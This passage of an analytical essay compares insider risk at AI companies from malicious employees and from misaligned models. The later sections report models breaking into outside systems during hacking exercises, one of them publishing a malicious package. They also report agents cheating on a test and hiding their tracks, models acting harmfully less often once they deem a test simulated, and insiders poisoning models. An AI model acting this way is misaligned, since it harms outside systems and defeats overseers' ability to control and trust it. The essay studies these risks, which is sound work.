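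Recruitment by outsiders also raises the rate of theft. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group. Evidence that this is happening at AI companies is still limited, mostly to allegations like those in the OpenAI recorder case. But an employee could also volunteer, as Fuchs and Hall did.

Executives are the hardest group to compare with laboratory staff. The director of a biodefense laboratory works under rules written by the government, whereas an AI company writes many of its own, and the people who approve them may also be able to grant exceptions or switch off the monitoring. The laboratory cases provide no rate at which leaders abuse such powers. Groves overruled a security officer to clear Oppenheimer, but he had the authority to do so and meant no harm. An executive's motive might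 also differ, since a person who controls a research-grade model could use it to gain power without wanting anyone to die.

### Are the rates too low or too high?

The first argument that the rates are too low for AI staff concerns theft. The Manhattan Project had at least five spies despite its large security force. AI companies have weaker defenses and an asset that several governments want. The security standard that Anthropic uses is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, it made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models used inside AI companies, puts leading companies at roughly the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, a level meant to stop insiders and criminal gangs. That rating suggests better protection against insiders than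 Anthropic's own standard does.

A single theft can also lead to many further harms, because an employee who passes on stolen weights could give access to more people than the company employs.

The argument also applies to deadly attacks. If laboratory safeguards stopped three of every four attackers, the rate without them would be 16 per million people a year, or 0.08 attackers a year among 5,000 people. A future model might also help someone start an epidemic, which could kill far more people than the anthrax letters did, even if attacks were no more frequent.

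One argument that the rates are too high is that there can't be more attackers than people who want to attack, however many people have the means. A model can give an AI employee the knowledge of an experienced microbiologist, but thousands of experienced microbiologists have had both that knowledge and the bacteria for decades, and at most one is known to have killed anyone with them.

The results could be more than 100 times lower than those from the main biodefense rate. If AI staff attempt attacks as often as Righetti estimates biologists do, and one attempt in ten succeeds, a company of 5,000 would have 0.00015 successful attackers a year, or about one every 6,700 years. With 50,000 people, it would be about one every 670 years.

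For deadly attacks, the second argument is currently stronger. Lacking a laboratory is a serious obstacle, so 4 per million is probably too high for a typical software engineer. It may be about right for the few biologists whose job is to test models without filters, because they have training and unrestricted access.

The theft rate among all Americans with clearances looks much too low for AI staff, since few clearance holders had secrets this valuable. The rate for the whole Manhattan Project is a better starting point, and it implies about one spy every ten years at a company of 5,000. The true rate among the company's senior researchers could easily be several times higher.

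### Keeping a model in-house

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using a model it called Model 2 and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest other model at the time. On a test built from real problems that Anthropic's researchers had faced, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of the problems, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi.

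Keeping a model in-house greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse it. How much this helps depends on how dangerous each remaining person is:

**break-even ratio = public users ÷ people with internal access**

Suppose the company has 5,000 staff, and 100 million people would use the model if the company released it. The staff as a group would pose as much risk as the public only if the average employee were 20,000 times as dangerous as the average user. If 50,000 people had internal access, the average person with access would have to be 2,000 times as dangerous.

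Weaker filters on internal use could make up part of that difference. If the public version's filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful attempts that would otherwise succeed, an attempt without the filter is 100 times as likely to succeed. Internal use by 5,000 people would then carry 0.5 percent as much risk as public use, and internal use by 50,000 would carry 5 percent. If the company also uses a stronger model internally than the one it sells, making success another ten times as likely, those figures rise to 5 percent and 50 percent. A company that counts only its own employees could therefore badly underestimate the risk from internal use.

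These percentages are not a reason to release a model. A company that releases a model normally keeps using it too, so release adds risk from the public to the risk from insiders.

People do try to misuse public models. In one case Anthropic disclosed in September, according to the news outlet WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

Internal filters are also weaker. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September that companies often use new models before testing them thoroughly or turning on their safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Some internal models are riskier by design. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without built-in refusals and versions trained to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, which companies use to find out how much harm a model could do. Usually only a small team needs these models,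 so a company can greatly reduce the risk by giving nobody else access.

The ratio also leaves out a drawback of keeping a model in-house. Ben_N, drawing on an argument by the forecaster Eli Lifland, says that if companies use their best models for research while everyone else has weaker ones, society gets less warning of what is coming and less chance to examine it. Ben_N suggests that when a model seems too dangerous for the public, the company should also ask whether it is too dangerous for its own staff. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

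### What Anthropic's policy says about malicious insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the most demanding statement about insiders. It recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for the possibility that someone secretly alters a model. Anthropic expects this to require rules for internal use and controls that the chief executive and the most privileged engineers can't bypass.

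This is the right standard because it doesn't depend on guessing who is trustworthy. If the company met it, even the Los Alamos rate would be tolerable for this kind of misuse, because the insiders could do little with their access.

But this advice is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. A company that slowed down to meet the standard might fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic's own plan to log all critical development work would detect some insiders but would not by itself stop them.

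The recommendation also applies only at the policy's highest threshold, when AI could replace the company's research staff or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A lower threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon. At that threshold, the policy asks developers to guard against misuse of their products and theft of weights, but doesn't mention employees who misuse internal tools. An employee with an unfiltered model could do harm well before AI can replace researchers, so the protection against insiders comes too late.

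### Human insiders and misaligned models

Like its staff, an AI company's own models have inside access. They write code, run experiments and sometimes start other models. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of models acting outside their limits.

Anthropic described four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, a model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real.

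These incidents don't give a single rate to compare with the rates for people, because the figure depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about 43 runs per million. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity, or about 0.015 per million. When researchers rebuilt one of the situations as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, or 800,000 per million.

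All three figures are correct, but they differ widely because each covers a different set of cases. The first covers exercises in which a model might have reached the internet, the second covers a huge mixture of mostly unrelated work, and the third covers one situation chosen because the model had already behaved badly in it. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and tests the 141,000 runs covered. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what even the first figure measures.

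None of these figures can be compared with 4 per million person-years. A run may last minutes or, as in these incidents, 10 to 34 hours, while a person-year covers everything someone does in a year. The models had also been told to attack something, whereas a laboratory worker who attacks has to come up with the idea. Finally, the human rate counts killers, while the model rates count break-ins.

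Copies of a model are also much more alike than people are. If one scientist in 250,000 becomes a killer, the rest may be harmless, but when one copy of a model breaks into a company, other copies will probably do the same under the same conditions. A single flaw could therefore cause no incidents for a year and then hundreds in a week.

This similarity also helps researchers, who can put the same model back in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody could do with Bruce Ivins. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that a model's behavior in an artificial test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic has the same worry about its newer models, which took harmful actions in about 30 percent of the rebuilt tests, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

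Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That may be true of the damage, since deleting a database does the same harm whether a person or a model does it, but the causes differ. Anthropic found that its models were reckless in pursuing their assigned tasks but had no goals beyond them and didn't try to hide what they had done. They resemble a technician who skips a safety check more than a scientist who mails anthrax. In a more worrying case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Sam Manning of GovAI told reporters that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, according to Gioino.

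Whether employees or models pose the greater risk inside a company depends on the kind of harm. Models probably already cause more unauthorized break-ins than malicious employees do, and their runs far outnumber the staff. People remain the greater danger for theft of secrets, because they have reasons to sell or give them away, and foreign governments know how to deal with them. For mass killing, there is no known case involving either the employees or the models of an AI company. Applying the laboratory rate to 5,000 employees gives a rough figure of 0.02 cases a year, but there is no comparable record for estimating a rate for models.

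The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the break-ins. It also reports that senior staff disagreed about the change. These labels don't correspond to published probabilities, so they can't show which risk is greater either.

The balance of insider risk is likely to shift from people toward models, because the risk from people grows roughly with the number of employees, while the risk from models grows with the amount of work a company hands over to them. In its February risk report, Anthropic said that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. The Next Web reported that by August, Claude was writing a large majority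 of the code added to the company's main software.

The two risks can also combine. Martin and Mercer warn that a malicious employee could subvert an AI system, for example with hidden instructions or corrupted training data. Anthropic considers the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low, partly because few people would want a catastrophe. thezvi objects that someone could plant a flaw for a lesser purpose and cause something much worse than they intended. Investigators might then find the misbehaving model long before they found the person who tampered with it.
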